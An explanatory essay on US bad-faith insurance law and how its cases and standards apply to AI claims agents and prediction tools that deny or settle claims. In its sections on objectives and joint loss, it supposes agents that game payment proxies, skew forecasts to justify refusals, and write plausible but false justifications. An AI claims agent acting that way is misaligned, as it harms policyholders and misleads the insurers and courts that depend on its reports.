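# Bad-faith insurance law and the objectives of AI claims agents

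## How insurance claims are decided and what has been automated

Bad-faith insurance law lets policyholders in the United States recover damages beyond their policy benefits from an insurer that mishandles a claim. The law varies by state and comes from both court decisions and statutes. It developed around human adjusters, the employees or contractors who investigate losses for an insurer and work out what it should pay. Insurers now use software for parts of that work, and the newest software can talk to a claimant, read the file and write the letters. An AI system that carries out steps of claims handling in this way is a claims agent. How the older rules apply to it depends on the steps in handling a claim and which of them software now performs.

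### The path of a claim

Suppose a driver skids on ice and hits another car. She calls her auto insurer to report the damage to her own car. This report, which insurers call the first notice of loss, opens a file. An adjuster then investigates, which may mean taking her statement, collecting photographs and the police report, and sending someone to look at the car. Next, the adjuster checks whether the policy was in force that day and whether its terms cover this loss. A policy might exclude accidents that happen while the driver is delivering food for pay, so where she was going can decide the claim. If the policy covers the loss, the adjuster values it, subtracts the deductible (the first part of a loss, which she has agreed to pay herself) and pays the rest. If not, the insurer denies the claim. She can then ask the insurer to reconsider, complain to the state's insurance department, or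 sue. An auto claim takes 22.3 days on average to resolve and a home claim about 23.9, according to Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026).

An insurer can mishandle a claim without denying it. For example, it can accept that the policy covers a damaged bumper but price a repair when the policy calls for a replacement, and the driver may never notice.

Her claim for her own car is a first-party claim, which a policyholder makes on her own policy for her own loss. The other driver, who has a sore neck and a damaged car, has a third-party claim. He says she injured him, and her insurer defends her and may settle with him on her behalf. Only she is the insurer's customer, and how the insurer treats him matters a good deal to her because she may have to pay any part of a verdict above her policy limit.

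Treatment for the wrist falls to a health insurer, and health insurers often decide whether to pay before treatment happens. For many procedures, the doctor must first obtain prior authorization, the insurer's advance agreement to pay. The insurer usually checks for medical necessity, meaning whether the patient's condition calls for this treatment under the terms of the plan. Insurers call these checks utilization management. A patient who is refused can generally appeal to the insurer and then, in many cases, to an outside reviewer. Delay does more harm here than in a car claim, since a patient who cannot pay for rehabilitation may go without it.

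Ordinary contract law does little to discourage an insurer from wrongly refusing to pay a first-party claim. In *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, Schwarcz (2026) describes refusal as a one-sided gamble in which the insurer keeps the money if the policyholder gives up and generally pays only what it already owed if she sues and wins. Customers also cannot easily protect themselves when they buy a policy. They can do little to judge in advance how reliably a company pays, they cannot in practice buy a contractual promise of fair handling, and many lack the expertise to tell a justified denial from an unjustified one. Courts and legislatures added remedies beyond the policy benefits to change insurers' incentives.

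### Rules, predictions and language models

Automation in claims departments is decades old, and the word covers systems that have little in common.

The oldest kind of claims automation uses fixed rules, which a person writes in advance and the software applies in the same way to every claim. Property insurers have long used one such program, Xactimate, to estimate repair costs, and health insurers could hardly process their volume of claims without rules of some kind. Cigna's PxDx system, which reportedly flags claims whose diagnosis and treatment codes do not match, is also rule-based. Someone who wants to know why such a system flagged a claim can, at least in principle, read the rule.

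Developers build a prediction tool by training a model on past cases. The model then outputs a forecast or score for a new case, such as the likely cost of fixing a dented door shown in a photograph, the chance that a claim is fraudulent, or, with the nH Predict tool that UnitedHealthcare and Humana use, the expected length of a patient's stay in a nursing facility. With the same model, an adjuster may treat the number as one piece of evidence among several, or a manager may make it a ceiling on what the insurer will pay for. Much of the litigation over AI in claims concerns how people used these numbers.

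The newest form of automation is the agent built on a large language model, which takes instructions in ordinary language, holds a conversation, and uses other software to look things up or file a form. The insurer Travelers launched one in February 2026 for customers who call to report damage to a car. Travelers (2026) says the assistant explains the relevant parts of the policy, helps the caller decide whether to file, guides them through submission, and then hands over to a digital service for photographs, appraisals and repair bookings. Callers can ask for a human specialist at any point. The assistant started in eight states and went countrywide within two months, and 85–90% of the customers who use it now complete their filing through it, according to OpenAI (2026), which supplies the underlying models. It handles the first stage of a claim, notice of loss, and neither company describes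 it as deciding coverage or setting an amount.

Other insurers use language models internally to summarise claim files and draft letters. Schwarcz finds this perhaps the most troubling use he surveys in property and casualty insurance (the branch that covers cars, homes and liability). A summary determines which facts an adjuster sees first, and an adjuster with forty open files may not see many others.

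### How widely insurers use them

The best figures on insurers' use of AI come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate. Groups of states surveyed insurers in four lines of business between 2021 and 2025, and *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compiles the results. The percentages below count insurers that use AI, plan to use it or are exploring it.

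| Line of insurance | Survey year | Insurers answering | AI in any function | AI in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 80% |
| Homeowners | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 60% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | not given |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% | 54% |

The 92% for health represents 86 of 93 insurers. The NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* list 78 that already use AI and eight more with plans or an interest. The usual headline figure, which Cole and colleagues print beside the others, is 84% because it covers only the 78 already using AI.

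These numbers include companies that only plan to use AI. In auto insurance, 70% of companies reported using AI in claims, according to a Vermont regulator cited in Mondaq (2022), while the 80% figure also counts companies that intend to use it. In health insurance, 50 companies were using AI for claims adjudication or preparing to, and 31 of them had it in production.

The health survey can understate automation because of how regulators defined AI. They counted systems that find patterns without a programmer fixing the result in advance, and left out scorecards and other deterministic tools, so a rule that compares two billing codes would not count. An insurer could therefore automate a large share of its denials with fixed rules and still truthfully report no AI in claims. The lines of business are also hard to compare, because the life and health surveys expressly included generalized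 linear models, a standard statistical technique that actuaries used long before anyone called it AI. The auto survey dates from 2021, before language-model agents existed as products.

For a claimant, it matters more whether AI decides claims or only assists the people who do, and the surveys clearly suggest that it mostly assists. Nearly half of the auto insurers already used AI as a source of information for adjusters, more than for any other purpose in claims. Cole and colleagues report that AI systems in claims and fraud detection more often augment or support human decisions than replace them. In the health survey, regulators asked each company what share of its algorithms ran with no human intervention. Of 84 answers, 54 were zero and 21 were 5%. The highest answer, given by two companies, was 75%.

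One of the insurers called that question "very poorly worded" and asked whether to count decisions by number or by impact. A share of algorithms measures neither, because an automated tool that handles a million claims a year counts the same as one that sorts incoming mail.

The data on prior authorization are more detailed, because the regulators asked about approvals and denials separately. Of the 76 insurers selling individual health policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to help approve requests, and 29 had such a system in production. Only nine were using, planning or exploring AI to help deny them, and four had such a system in production. One company explained that its model was meant to either approve a request automatically or pass it to a human for normal review, and never to deny one. According to Schwarcz, property and casualty insurers also fully automate simple approvals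 but leave any decision that hurts the customer to trained people. Lemonade reported that software alone handled roughly 55% of its claim approvals by the end of 2025.

An insurer can reasonably let a machine approve claims, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money but does not harm the policyholder. But a system that can only approve still sorts policyholders. The claims it does not approve go to a slower queue, perhaps with a score or a summary attached, and the person who reviews one already knows that the machine did not approve it. Insurers disclose little that would show whether that person then exercises any judgment. The survey answers are the companies' own descriptions of themselves, though the states promised not to use them to assess compliance, which removes one reason to answer inaccurately.

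Company statements since then describe AI taking on more of the communication with customers. Kell (2025) reported in *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* that in January 2025 all 14,000 of the Allstate staff who investigate claims were using a generative AI tool, which helped to write some 50,000 customer messages a day. People still made the decisions, an approach that Zulfi Jeevanjee, the company's chief information officer, called "a little bit cautious". He expected that at some point AI would hold the conversation with a human in the background. Jeevanjee also said that claims staff no longer wrote most of the messages and only checked them for accuracy, according to InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says*. By November 2026 Allstate had an AI customer-service agent answering a range of inquiries and planned a personal assistant for early 2027,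 according to Hemenway (2026), in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*.

Vendors advertise more automation than insurers acknowledge using. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) reports that CLARA Analytics, which sells software for claims departments, launched what the company calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. This sales description does not establish that any insurer has handed over a whole claim. State Farm was planning to add 3,000 claims jobs in 2027. The public evidence up to late 2026 supports only the conclusion that language-model agents take reports of loss and write to claimants at large American insurers, software approves many simple claims on its own, and few insurers acknowledge letting AI deny a claim.

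### Objectives, constraints and proxies

An objective is what people build, train or instruct a system to maximise or minimise. A constraint is a rule the system must follow regardless of its objective, such as a deadline for answering the claimant or a ban on sending denials that no person has approved. A proxy is a quantity used in place of what someone cares about, usually because it is easier to measure.

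An insurance policy promises that the insurer will pay exactly what it owes, but checking whether it did means working the claim again. Claims departments therefore rely on proxies such as average payment per claim, which is available every morning. If an insurer owes $2,000 on one collision claim and $8,000 on another, an agent that pays $5,000 on each matches the correct average but gets both claims wrong. An agent that underpays each claim by $500 lowers the average to $4,500, which looks like an improvement to a manager who watches only the average. The average would fall by the same amount if the agent had instead caught $1,000 of padding in the repair bills.

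Insurers also use a measure that comes closer to accuracy, called leakage. The consultancy Bain defines it as the difference between what an insurer pays and what it owes under the contract, and expects generative AI to reduce it by 30% to 50%. Taken literally, that definition includes underpayments. In practice, an insurer that audits its files to save money will look for overpayments, and a system trained on the audit results would learn to find little else.

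Adding constraints to an AI claims agent does not fix a bad objective. An agent told to minimise payments and to answer within fifteen days can do both by making a low offer on day two. Each further constraint rules out some ways of underpaying, but the agent will still search among the rest.

With fixed rules, only the people who choose the rules have an objective. Developers of a prediction tool aim for an accurate forecast, and a cost target usually enters later, when someone decides how to use the forecast. A claims agent can be given an objective directly, either in its instructions or through the score its developers reward in training, and it then pursues that objective at every step it handles. For example, an assistant that helps callers decide whether to report a loss could lower an insurer's payments without denying any claims, by dwelling on the deductible and the risk of a higher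 premium. A change to its instructions would be enough to make it do this. Travelers presents its own assistant as a service to customers, and nothing in its account suggests that the assistant is designed this way.

A claims agent's instructions may come from an outside vendor rather than the insurer. Most health insurers that use AI build it with vendors' components or buy it whole, and auto and homeowners insurers rely mainly on vendors' models to set settlement amounts. The NAIC defines an AI system as one that produces outputs "for a given set of objectives", but the definition does not specify who sets those objectives or which ones the law permits.

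## When a denied claim becomes bad faith

Courts first limited how an insurer may pursue its own savings in cases about human adjusters, and Jerome Gruenberg brought the leading one. He owned the Brass Rail, a Los Angeles restaurant and cocktail lounge that three companies insured for a total of $35,000. It burned in November 1969. By his account, an adjuster working for the insurers told an arson investigator that Gruenberg carried too much insurance, and prosecutors charged him with arson. The insurers' lawyers then demanded that he answer questions under oath. On his lawyer's advice, he refused while the charges were pending, and the insurers denied his claim because he had not appeared. After a magistrate dismissed the charges, Gruenberg offered to answer the questions, but the insurers still refused to pay.

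In *Gruenberg v. Aetna Ins. Co.* (1973), the California Supreme Court held that these facts, if Gruenberg could prove them, amounted to a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can recover more than the contract promised. The court had already required insurers to accept reasonable settlements when a third party sued their policyholder, and it now held that the same duty of good faith forbids them to unreasonably withhold payment on a first-party claim. The law imposes this duty independently of the policy's terms, so Gruenberg's failure to appear could not release the insurers from it, even if he had broken a condition of the policy. If a claims agent closes every file with a missed deadline, the insurer may owe no benefits on those claims, but it must still have acted fairly in setting the deadline and holding the policyholder to it.

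Five years later, the Wisconsin Supreme Court gave the tort a more exact test in *Anderson v. Continental Ins. Co.* (1978). The Andersons came home to find oil and smoke residue on their walls, furniture and clothes, apparently from a furnace fire. They alleged that the company adjusting the claim for their insurer made offers unrelated to the damage. They sent that company a sworn, itemised proof of loss for $4,611.77, which it returned. They then sent the proof to the insurer's head office in New York, where executives circulated it for a month before returning it.

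To win, the court said, a policyholder must show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for denying the claim, and that the insurer knew this or recklessly disregarded it. The first requirement is objective and depends on whether a reasonable insurer would have denied or delayed payment on the same facts. The second concerns the insurer's state of mind. The court allowed judges and juries to infer knowledge when an insurer is recklessly indifferent to the facts or to the proofs that a policyholder submits, so an insurer that refuses to read a file cannot use its ignorance of the contents as a defense.

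### Wrong, unreasonable and knowing denials

Suppose the driver who skidded on ice has a policy that excludes accidents during paid food delivery. Her insurer denies the claim, and a jury later finds that she was driving home from a friend's house. If a witness had seen a delivery bag on her front seat, and her phone showed that she had used a delivery app that evening, the denial was wrong but reasonable. The insurer owes her the repair costs and usually little more. If the insurer's only evidence was that she had once worked for a delivery company, the denial was unreasonable. If the adjuster also had the company's records showing that she had quit in the spring, the denial was knowingly unreasonable.

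In Wisconsin, the tort covers only denials that the adjuster knows have no reasonable basis and cases where the adjuster avoids opening the records because they might help the claimant. Even when a claimant proves bad faith, *Anderson* allows punitive damages, which a jury awards to punish and deter, only for oppression, fraud or malice. It allows damages for emotional distress only if the distress is severe and the claimant has suffered other substantial harm.

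Most bad-faith disputes are over whether the insurer had a reasonable basis for denying the claim. It had one if the claim was fairly debatable, meaning that the insurer could reasonably dispute it on the facts or the law. The Iowa Supreme Court's decision in *Bellville v. Farm Bureau Mutual Insurance Co.* (2005) shows how much leeway this gives insurers. Roger Bellville's motorcycle hit a car that was turning across his path, and his wife, Sue Ellen, died at the scene. The other driver had only $50,000 of liability insurance and few assets. Bellville claimed on his own underinsured motorist coverage, which pays when the person at fault has too little insurance, and eventually demanded $270,000. Farm Bureau refused, valuing the damages at $300,000 and putting 30% of the fault on Bellville.

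A jury put the damages at $756,714.95 and Bellville's share of the fault at 5%. Farm Bureau had valued the loss at less than half that amount, and another jury found that it had acted in bad faith and awarded punitive damages. The state's highest court threw out the bad-faith verdict. It defined a claim as fairly debatable if it is "open to dispute on any logical basis", and said a judge should decide whether an issue was debatable, not which party turned out to be right. Fault was debatable because the investigating officer had reported that Bellville ran the traffic signal. The damages were debatable because nobody can predict with any precision what a jury will award for the loss of a spouse's companionship.

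The defence is also strong because judges can often apply it without a jury. *Application of the "Fairly Debatable" Standard in Other Jurisdictions* attributes this approach to most states that have addressed the point. *Bellville* quotes a treatise that goes further, saying an insurer should defeat a bad-faith claim unless the evidence on the claim under the policy is so one-sided that the policyholder should win that claim without a jury. A federal court in Iowa declined to read *Bellville* as making that rule automatic, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Federal Court Rejects Automatic "Directed Verdict" Rule* (2006). Judges can also decide the bad-faith question in the policyholder's favour without a jury. In a case that reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2003), the trial judge ruled that the insurer's conduct was bad faith under the *Anderson* test and left the jury to decide only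 the damages, which included $3.5 million in punitive damages.

States differ more over the insurer's state of mind. Alabama, among the states most protective of insurers, requires conscious intent, and even wanton claims handling is not enough, according to an outline by the law firm Carr Allison. Colorado's highest court required knowledge or reckless disregard in a 1985 workers' compensation case, which the Minnesota House of Representatives quotes in a comparison of state laws. Iowa's standard is looser and requires only that the insurer had reason to know it lacked a reasonable basis. In Arizona, a fairly debatable claim does not always protect the insurer. Jurors can still consider whether the insurer investigated, evaluated or processed the claim unreasonably and was conscious of doing so, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Defenses to the Tort of Bad Faith* (2015).

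Washington does not require the mental element. Conduct is bad faith there if it is "unreasonable, frivolous, or unfounded" and harms the policyholder, according to *"Extracontractual" Claims in the Context of Environmental Insurance Coverage Claims*. This difference matters for automated claims because a policyholder in Alabama has to find a person who intended the misconduct, and one in Washington does not.

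### Bad handling of a claim the insurer did not owe

Procedural bad faith is bad faith in how an insurer investigated or handled a claim, rather than in its final decision on coverage. Schwarcz finds that a growing number of state courts draw this distinction, but that almost none let a policyholder recover for bad procedure alone. Most require at least that the insurer's coverage decision was wrong. Others treat a poor investigation mainly as evidence that the insurer knew, or did not care, that it lacked a good reason to deny the claim.

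Cherri Walker, a respiratory therapist with fibromyalgia, rheumatoid arthritis and chronic pain, lost her bad-faith claim under Alabama's rule. Her disability insurer paid for 24 months and then stopped, because after that the policy covered only people who could not do any suitable job. The Social Security Administration had found her disabled, but the insurer relied on two doctors, one of whom suggests no work restrictions in the opinion, and on a rehabilitation specialist who listed jobs she could do. The trial judge dismissed her bad-faith claim, and a jury then awarded her $160,342 for breach of contract.

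The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld both results in *Walker v. Life Insurance Company of North America* (2023). Walker had argued that the insurer failed to investigate properly. In Alabama, even that kind of claim fails if the insurer had an arguable reason when it denied the benefits, however flawed its investigation was. The court found few faults here anyway, since the insurer had acknowledged the Social Security decision in its letters and its experts had engaged with her doctors' findings.

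In Iowa, a sloppy investigation can help show that an insurer should have known it had no reasonable basis for the denial, but it does not by itself support a bad-faith claim if an objectively reasonable basis existed. Under *Bellville*, an insurer may also stop investigating once it has enough evidence to justify a denial. A policyholder who thinks that evidence is wrong must prove it.

The main authority on the other side is a case that arose from a mudslide. Coventry Associates was building apartments on a hillside in Renton, Washington, when heavy rain sent mud through a retaining wall and onto the site. The insurer's adjuster looked at the wall, read two of the policy's six forms, and denied the claim because the policy excluded damage to the wall. He did not investigate the cause of the slide, the damage to the rest of the project, or Coventry's lost business. The policy turned out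 not to cover the loss. For the appeal, the insurer conceded that it had investigated in bad faith but argued that this made no difference because it owed nothing.

In *Coventry Associates v. American States* (1998), the Washington Supreme Court held that an insurer can be liable for investigating a claim in bad faith even if the policy does not cover the loss. The court reasoned that a policyholder pays for fair handling as well as benefits, and that an insurer that does not investigate leaves the policyholder to do the insurer's job, as Coventry did by hiring its own engineers. But the court limited the remedy by refusing to presume harm, make the insurer cover the loss, or order a partial refund of the premium. Coventry could recover the expenses it proved the bad investigation had caused, along with ordinary tort damages. The court also excused honest mistakes by an insurer that decides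 on adequate information and does not give its own interests too much weight.

Washington later extended this rule to liability insurance, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Washington Supreme Court Holds That An Insurer Can Be Held Liable* (2008) reports. Arizona courts had taken a similar position earlier, upholding a bad-faith award in a case where the jury found that the insurer had not broken the contract. Coventry relied on that decision.

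### When a model makes the denial

None of these cases involved a prediction tool or an AI claims agent. The courts' reasoning still applies reasonably well to software, but how it applies varies by state and is less certain than the rules themselves.

Suppose a homeowner's pipe bursts, and she sends her insurer photographs and a report in which a plumber states that the pipe split that morning. The policy covers sudden leaks and excludes slow ones. A model trained on past claims classifies hers as a slow leak, and the insurer denies the claim. Experienced adjusters agree with the model 97% of the time, and the insurer argues that it was reasonable to rely on a tool with that record.

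But the insurer needs a reasonable basis for denying her particular claim, and the model's record describes other people's claims. In *Bellville*, the policyholder's lawyers and experts relied on ranges of jury verdicts and on statistical analyses by research services. The court gave these little weight because a comparison is useful only to the extent that the facts are alike, and it was also wary of the insurer's reliance on earlier settlements. An insurer has the same problem if its only reason for a denial is that similar-looking claims were usually invalid.

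The insurer could argue that a model is a kind of expert, since Iowa lets an insurer prefer its own expert to the policyholder's. Farm Bureau was entitled to rely on a police report that Bellville's experts thought was mistaken, but the officer had spoken to both drivers, and the report included reasons that Bellville could try to rebut. A score of 0.91 for "slow leak" gives the homeowner no reasons to rebut. If the claims agent points to corrosion in one of her photographs, and the corrosion is there, a court could call the claim debatable. The insurer's position would be stronger still if the dispute were about the value of a sore neck, where a wide range of figures is defensible.

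Bad faith depends partly on what the insurer knew, and nobody who worked there believed that her claim was valid. In Wisconsin, she could argue that the plumber's report was a proof she had submitted, and that denying the claim without considering it was reckless indifference. Her case would be harder if the agent had considered the report but misread the date, because that looks like carelessness, which is not enough by itself in Iowa or Alabama. Her position improves once she writes back and points out the date, because the insurer has then been told of the error. A second automated denial would be much harder to defend than the first, and an insurer that lets an agent answer such letters by repeating its original reasons takes a considerable legal risk.

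A denial can be correct even if nobody investigated the claim. Suppose software rejects the homeowner's claim because a code on the plumber's bill does not match the type of loss. She sues, and the insurer's lawyers discover that her policy had lapsed a week before the leak. In Alabama her bad-faith claim fails, because breach of the insurance contract is an element of bad faith. A federal trial judge dismissed such a claim for that reason in *Voss v. State Farm*, as the Eleventh Circuit recounted on appeal. In Iowa the lapse is an objectively reasonable basis for the denial, and how the insurer reached its decision doesn't matter.

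A harder case is a denial that was wrong but that lawyers can later find an argument for. *Walker* requires an arguable reason at the time of the denial, and the trial judge in that case checked that the insurer had actually considered the medical opinions it cited. A policyholder could argue that an unread document in the file was not a reason for the denial. Insurers therefore have a practical motive to have a claims agent record the evidence it used when it makes the decision. They also have a motive to make sure that the record is true, because a language model can easily write a plausible justification for a result that something else produced.

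In Washington, the homeowner with the lapsed policy could sue because the insurer denied her claim without adequate information, and what the insurer knew would hardly be at issue. She would still have to prove harm, and if she paid $300 for another plumber's opinion, that may be most of what she can show. Bullivant's *Liability Insureds May Sue for Bad Faith* says actual damages would be minimal, if any, where a business had no coverage to begin with. For small claims, even the rule most favourable to policyholders gives an insurer little reason to fear a suit over a correct denial.

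*Coventry* does not require a human to investigate a claim. An AI claims agent that read all six forms and asked what had caused the mudslide would have done better than the adjuster. Schwarcz proposes changing the law so that courts treat automated denials without meaningful human oversight as powerful evidence of procedural bad faith.

### Knowing the error rate

An insurer that tests its tools will learn how often they are wrong. Does it then know that it is denying valid claims?

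If 3% of a tool's denials are wrong and it issues 10,000 of them, about 300 policyholders are losing money that the insurer owes them. But for bad faith under *Anderson*, the insurer must know, or recklessly disregard, that it has no reasonable basis for denying a particular claim, and the error rate does not identify the 300. *Artificial Intelligence in the Insurance Industry and Bad Faith Risk*, by three lawyers (Borja, Currie and Masters, 2026), points out that a perfect algorithm would generally cost too much to build, so users should always expect some errors. Human adjusters make errors too. If knowing about any error rate above zero were enough for bad faith, insurers that audit their work would be the most exposed to liability.

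The size of the error rate matters, however, and so does the way the insurer calculates it. A tool might review 100,000 claims, of which 95,000 are valid, and deny all 5,000 invalid claims and 3,000 of the valid ones. It would be right 97% of the time, but 3,000 of its 8,000 denials, or 37.5%, would be wrong. An insurer that knows this figure and sends out the denials without further review has a poor argument that the tool's output is a reasonable basis for any of them, or that it was merely careless.

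When the tool's errors cluster, the insurer comes even closer to knowing which individual claims it got wrong. Suppose an audit finds that the tool does well overall but usually mistakes a burst pipe for a slow leak in houses built before 1950. The insurer can then identify the claims the tool is likely to get wrong and send them to an adjuster at modest cost. If it does not, a jury could fairly call that reckless disregard. The review will not help much, however, if the adjuster simply agrees with the tool. Borja and colleagues cite research that people, including experts, tend to accept an algorithm's answer even when they suspect it is wrong.

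In states that accept recklessness, choosing not to measure errors is a weak strategy for an insurer, though all this could tempt one to try it. *Does an Insured Have to Wait to Pursue Bad Faith Part II*, on the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog, reproduces a jury instruction that allows jurors to infer reckless disregard when an insurer does not learn the true facts behind a claim. The instruction concerns the facts of one loss, not software testing, but an insurer that denies claims based on the output of a tool it has never checked has done little to learn the facts of any of them. Not measuring errors would probably protect an insurer better in Alabama, where the policyholder must show conscious intent.

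Policyholders may also use successful appeals as evidence of what an insurer knew, as the plaintiffs do in *Lokken*, the pending suit over UnitedHealthcare's use of nH Predict. Appeals are an imperfect measure because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those the insurer refused, but the insurer cannot easily deny having seen the results.

### Adjusters and software vendors

An insurer still owes the duty of good faith when it hires someone else to handle the claim. In *Anderson*, the insurer had handed everything to an adjusting company and still had to face the suit. In *Gruenberg*, the case continued against the three insurers, but the court dismissed the adjusting firm, the law firm and their employees because they were not parties to the insurance contract and so did not owe the duty that comes with it. The court did not consider whether they might have committed some other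 tort.

The question came up again in Washington after a motorcyclist hit Moun Keodalah's truck. Allstate's own accident reconstruction firm found that Keodalah had stopped at the stop sign and that the motorcyclist's speed, at least 60 miles an hour, caused the crash. Allstate still put 70% of the fault on Keodalah and offered him $1,600 on a policy with a $25,000 limit. Its adjuster testified that he had run the stop sign and been on his phone, and later admitted that neither was true. A jury found the motorcyclist entirely at fault and put Keodalah's losses at $108,868.20. He then sued Allstate and the adjuster for bad faith.

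Washington's insurance statute requires "all persons" to act in good faith in insurance matters, and an appeals court had read this to include adjusters. The state Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4 in *Keodalah v. Allstate Ins. Co.* (2019). It held that the statute does not itself give policyholders a right to sue, and that Keodalah could bring his claims against Allstate but not against its adjuster. Lawyers disagree about how far the decision goes. Cozen O'Connor, in *Washington Supreme Court Holds Claims Adjusters Cannot Be Personally Liable* (2019), reads it as also ruling out a duty for adjusters under judge-made law, while Leddy, in *Insurance Adjusters Not Liable Under Washington State Statutory Law* (2019), thinks the court left that question open.

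The appeals court's reading could also have made an outside firm that administers claims liable for bad faith, as Cozen O'Connor's *Individual Claim Adjuster Is Subject To Bad Faith and Consumer Protection Lawsuit* noted at the time. With that reading rejected, a policyholder in Washington or California has little legal basis for suing the maker of a claims agent for bad faith. The vendor has no contract with the policyholder and is usually less directly involved in the claim than the adjusters in these cases were.

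The outcome is less clear when the vendor knows something the insurer does not. Suppose a vendor's tests show that its AI agent misreads burst pipes in old houses, and the vendor doesn't tell the insurer. *Keodalah* repeats the general rule that an insurance company is bound by what its agents do within their authority. A firm that adjusts claims on an insurer's behalf is such an agent, but a company that only licenses software may not legally be one. The policyholder might then have to show that the insurer itself was reckless, perhaps because it never asked for the test results. Borja and colleagues advise insurers to vet AI vendors carefully, find out what data trained the system, and understand how people can manipulate it over its lifetime. An insurer that follows this advice will also learn more about the system's faults and will have to address them.

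## Equal consideration of the policyholder's interests

The duty of good faith in *Gruenberg* developed from third-party claims. A liability policy usually lets the insurer choose the lawyer and decide whether to settle. This works well while the policy limit is high enough to cover any likely verdict, because the insurer is spending its own money. When a verdict could exceed the limit, the insurer still decides, but the policyholder bears part of the risk.

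Suppose the man whose car was hit on the ice sues the woman who skidded into him, because his sore neck has turned out to be a damaged disc. Her policy limit is $100,000, and his lawyer offers to settle for that amount. He has a 40% chance of winning $300,000 at trial. Leaving legal fees aside, the insurer's expected cost of going to trial is $40,000, because it would pay at most the $100,000 limit. An insurer that counts only its own exposure therefore refuses the offer, leaving the woman with a 40% chance of owing the remaining $200,000 herself.

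### The duty to settle

Percy Sloan was driving a truck that hit a couple named Comunale in a crosswalk. His policy covered up to $10,000 for each injured person, but his insurer, Traders, refused to defend him because he did not own the truck. On the second day of the trial, the couple offered to settle for $4,000, which Sloan could not afford. He warned Traders that a verdict above his policy limits was highly probable. Traders still refused to pay, and the trial ended in a judgment of $25,000 for Mr. Comunale and $1,250 for his wife.

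In *Comunale v. Traders & General Ins. Co.* (1958), the California Supreme Court held Traders liable for the whole judgment, including the $15,000 above the policy limit. It reasoned that liability insurance commonly protects people by settling claims against them, so good faith requires an insurer to settle in an appropriate case even if the policy does not say so. The insurer must give the policyholder's interests "at least as much consideration" as its own when deciding whether to settle. The policy limit applies to what an insurer pays under the contract, not to damages for breaching it. Traders was liable even if its doubts about coverage had some basis, although a fairly debatable coverage question often protects an insurer in a first-party case.

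An insurer cannot tell from the phrase "at least as much consideration" which settlement offers it must accept. The court gave a test nine years later in *Crisci v. Security Ins. Co.* (1967). Rosina Crisci owned an apartment building and had $10,000 of liability coverage. A stair gave way under a tenant, June DiMare, and left her hanging 15 feet above the ground. She developed a severe psychosis. The insurer's lawyer and its claims manager both expected a verdict of at least $100,000 if jurors blamed the fall for the psychosis. They thought jurors probably would blame the fall unless there was evidence of earlier mental illness, and an extensive search found none.

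The insurer would pay only $3,000, for the physical injuries. It rejected a $9,000 settlement even when Crisci offered to contribute $2,500, which would have left the insurer paying $6,500. The jury awarded the DiMares $101,000. Crisci, a 70-year-old widow, became destitute, worked as a babysitter and attempted suicide. The court upheld awards to her of $91,000 for the part of the judgment above her policy limit and $25,000 for mental suffering. It said the test is whether "a prudent insurer without policy limits would have accepted the settlement ...".

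Without a policy limit, the insurer of the woman who skidded would face a 40% chance of paying the full $300,000. Its expected loss would be $120,000, so it would accept the $100,000 settlement offer.

| | Settle | Go to trial (expected cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's loss | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Policyholder's loss | $0 | $80,000 |
| Joint loss | $100,000 | $120,000 |

Lawyers call this test the "disregard the limits" rule. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted it in section 24 of its *Restatement of the Law of Liability Insurance* (2019). A restatement summarises judge-made law and does not bind courts. This one was so contentious that six governors wrote to the Institute about it, according to Feinman's *A User's Guide to the Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance* (2019). NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, objected that the draft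 settlement duty amounted to "quasi-strict liability" for verdicts above the limit.

That objection is overstated, because an insurer that turns down an unreasonably high offer is not liable under section 24, whatever the jury later awards. But it is partly right in practice, because jurors who know the verdict was $300,000 may well decide that $100,000 was obviously a good offer, and *Crisci* allows them to infer the value of a claim from the size of the verdict.

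True strict liability would make an insurer pay the whole verdict whenever it had refused an offer within the limit. An insurer could then minimise the joint loss by minimising its own. The *Crisci* court saw a good deal of justice in that rule but left the question open. According to the Restatement's notes, courts have not adopted the rule, and the main criticism is that any claimant could remove the policy limit just by making an offer within it, and premiums would rise.

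### Minimising the joint loss

The disregard-the-limits rule amounts to an explicit objective of minimising the combined expected loss of the insurer and the policyholder. In 1969, the Kansas Supreme Court similarly described equal consideration as weighing each part of the total risk regardless of who bears it. In the example, an insurer minimising only its own loss would refuse to settle for $100,000 unless it was certain to lose at trial, while an insurer minimising the combined loss would settle once the man's chance of winning passed one in three.

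Under section 24 of the Restatement, the insurer owes this duty only to its policyholder, so a claims agent with this objective would not count the claimant's own losses and could still bargain hard with him. But if the agent rejects a reasonable offer, the insurer bears the risk. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, an adjuster turns down a reasonable $45,000 offer because she honestly believes, from long experience, that the claimant will come down to $35,000. A jury could still find the refusal unreasonable. Most courts apply this objective standard to settlement decisions, so a policyholder whose insurer relied on software usually doesn't need to prove what anyone at the insurer knew.

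When deciding whether to settle, the insurer also may not consider the effect on its other claims. An insurer might refuse some reasonable offers to build a reputation for toughness, since lawyers who expect a refusal may ask for less next time. Section 24 rules this out and allows only strategic reasons that concern the suit at hand. A claims agent trained to minimise total payments across thousands of suits could learn to refuse offers for this purpose without anyone intending it, and would then expose one policyholder to ruin to save money on other people's suits.

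Even with the right objective, a claims agent needs honest forecasts. Crisci's insurer assumed that jurors would believe all of its psychiatrists and none of DiMare's, although a psychiatrist had told it that any group of 24 would split evenly between the two sides. In the example, cutting the man's chance of winning from 40% to 30% lowers the expected verdict to $90,000 and changes the decision from accepting the settlement to refusing it. An agent rewarded for low payments could skew its estimates and then apply the correct formula to them. A safer source for the forecast would be a prediction tool that its developers score only on accuracy.

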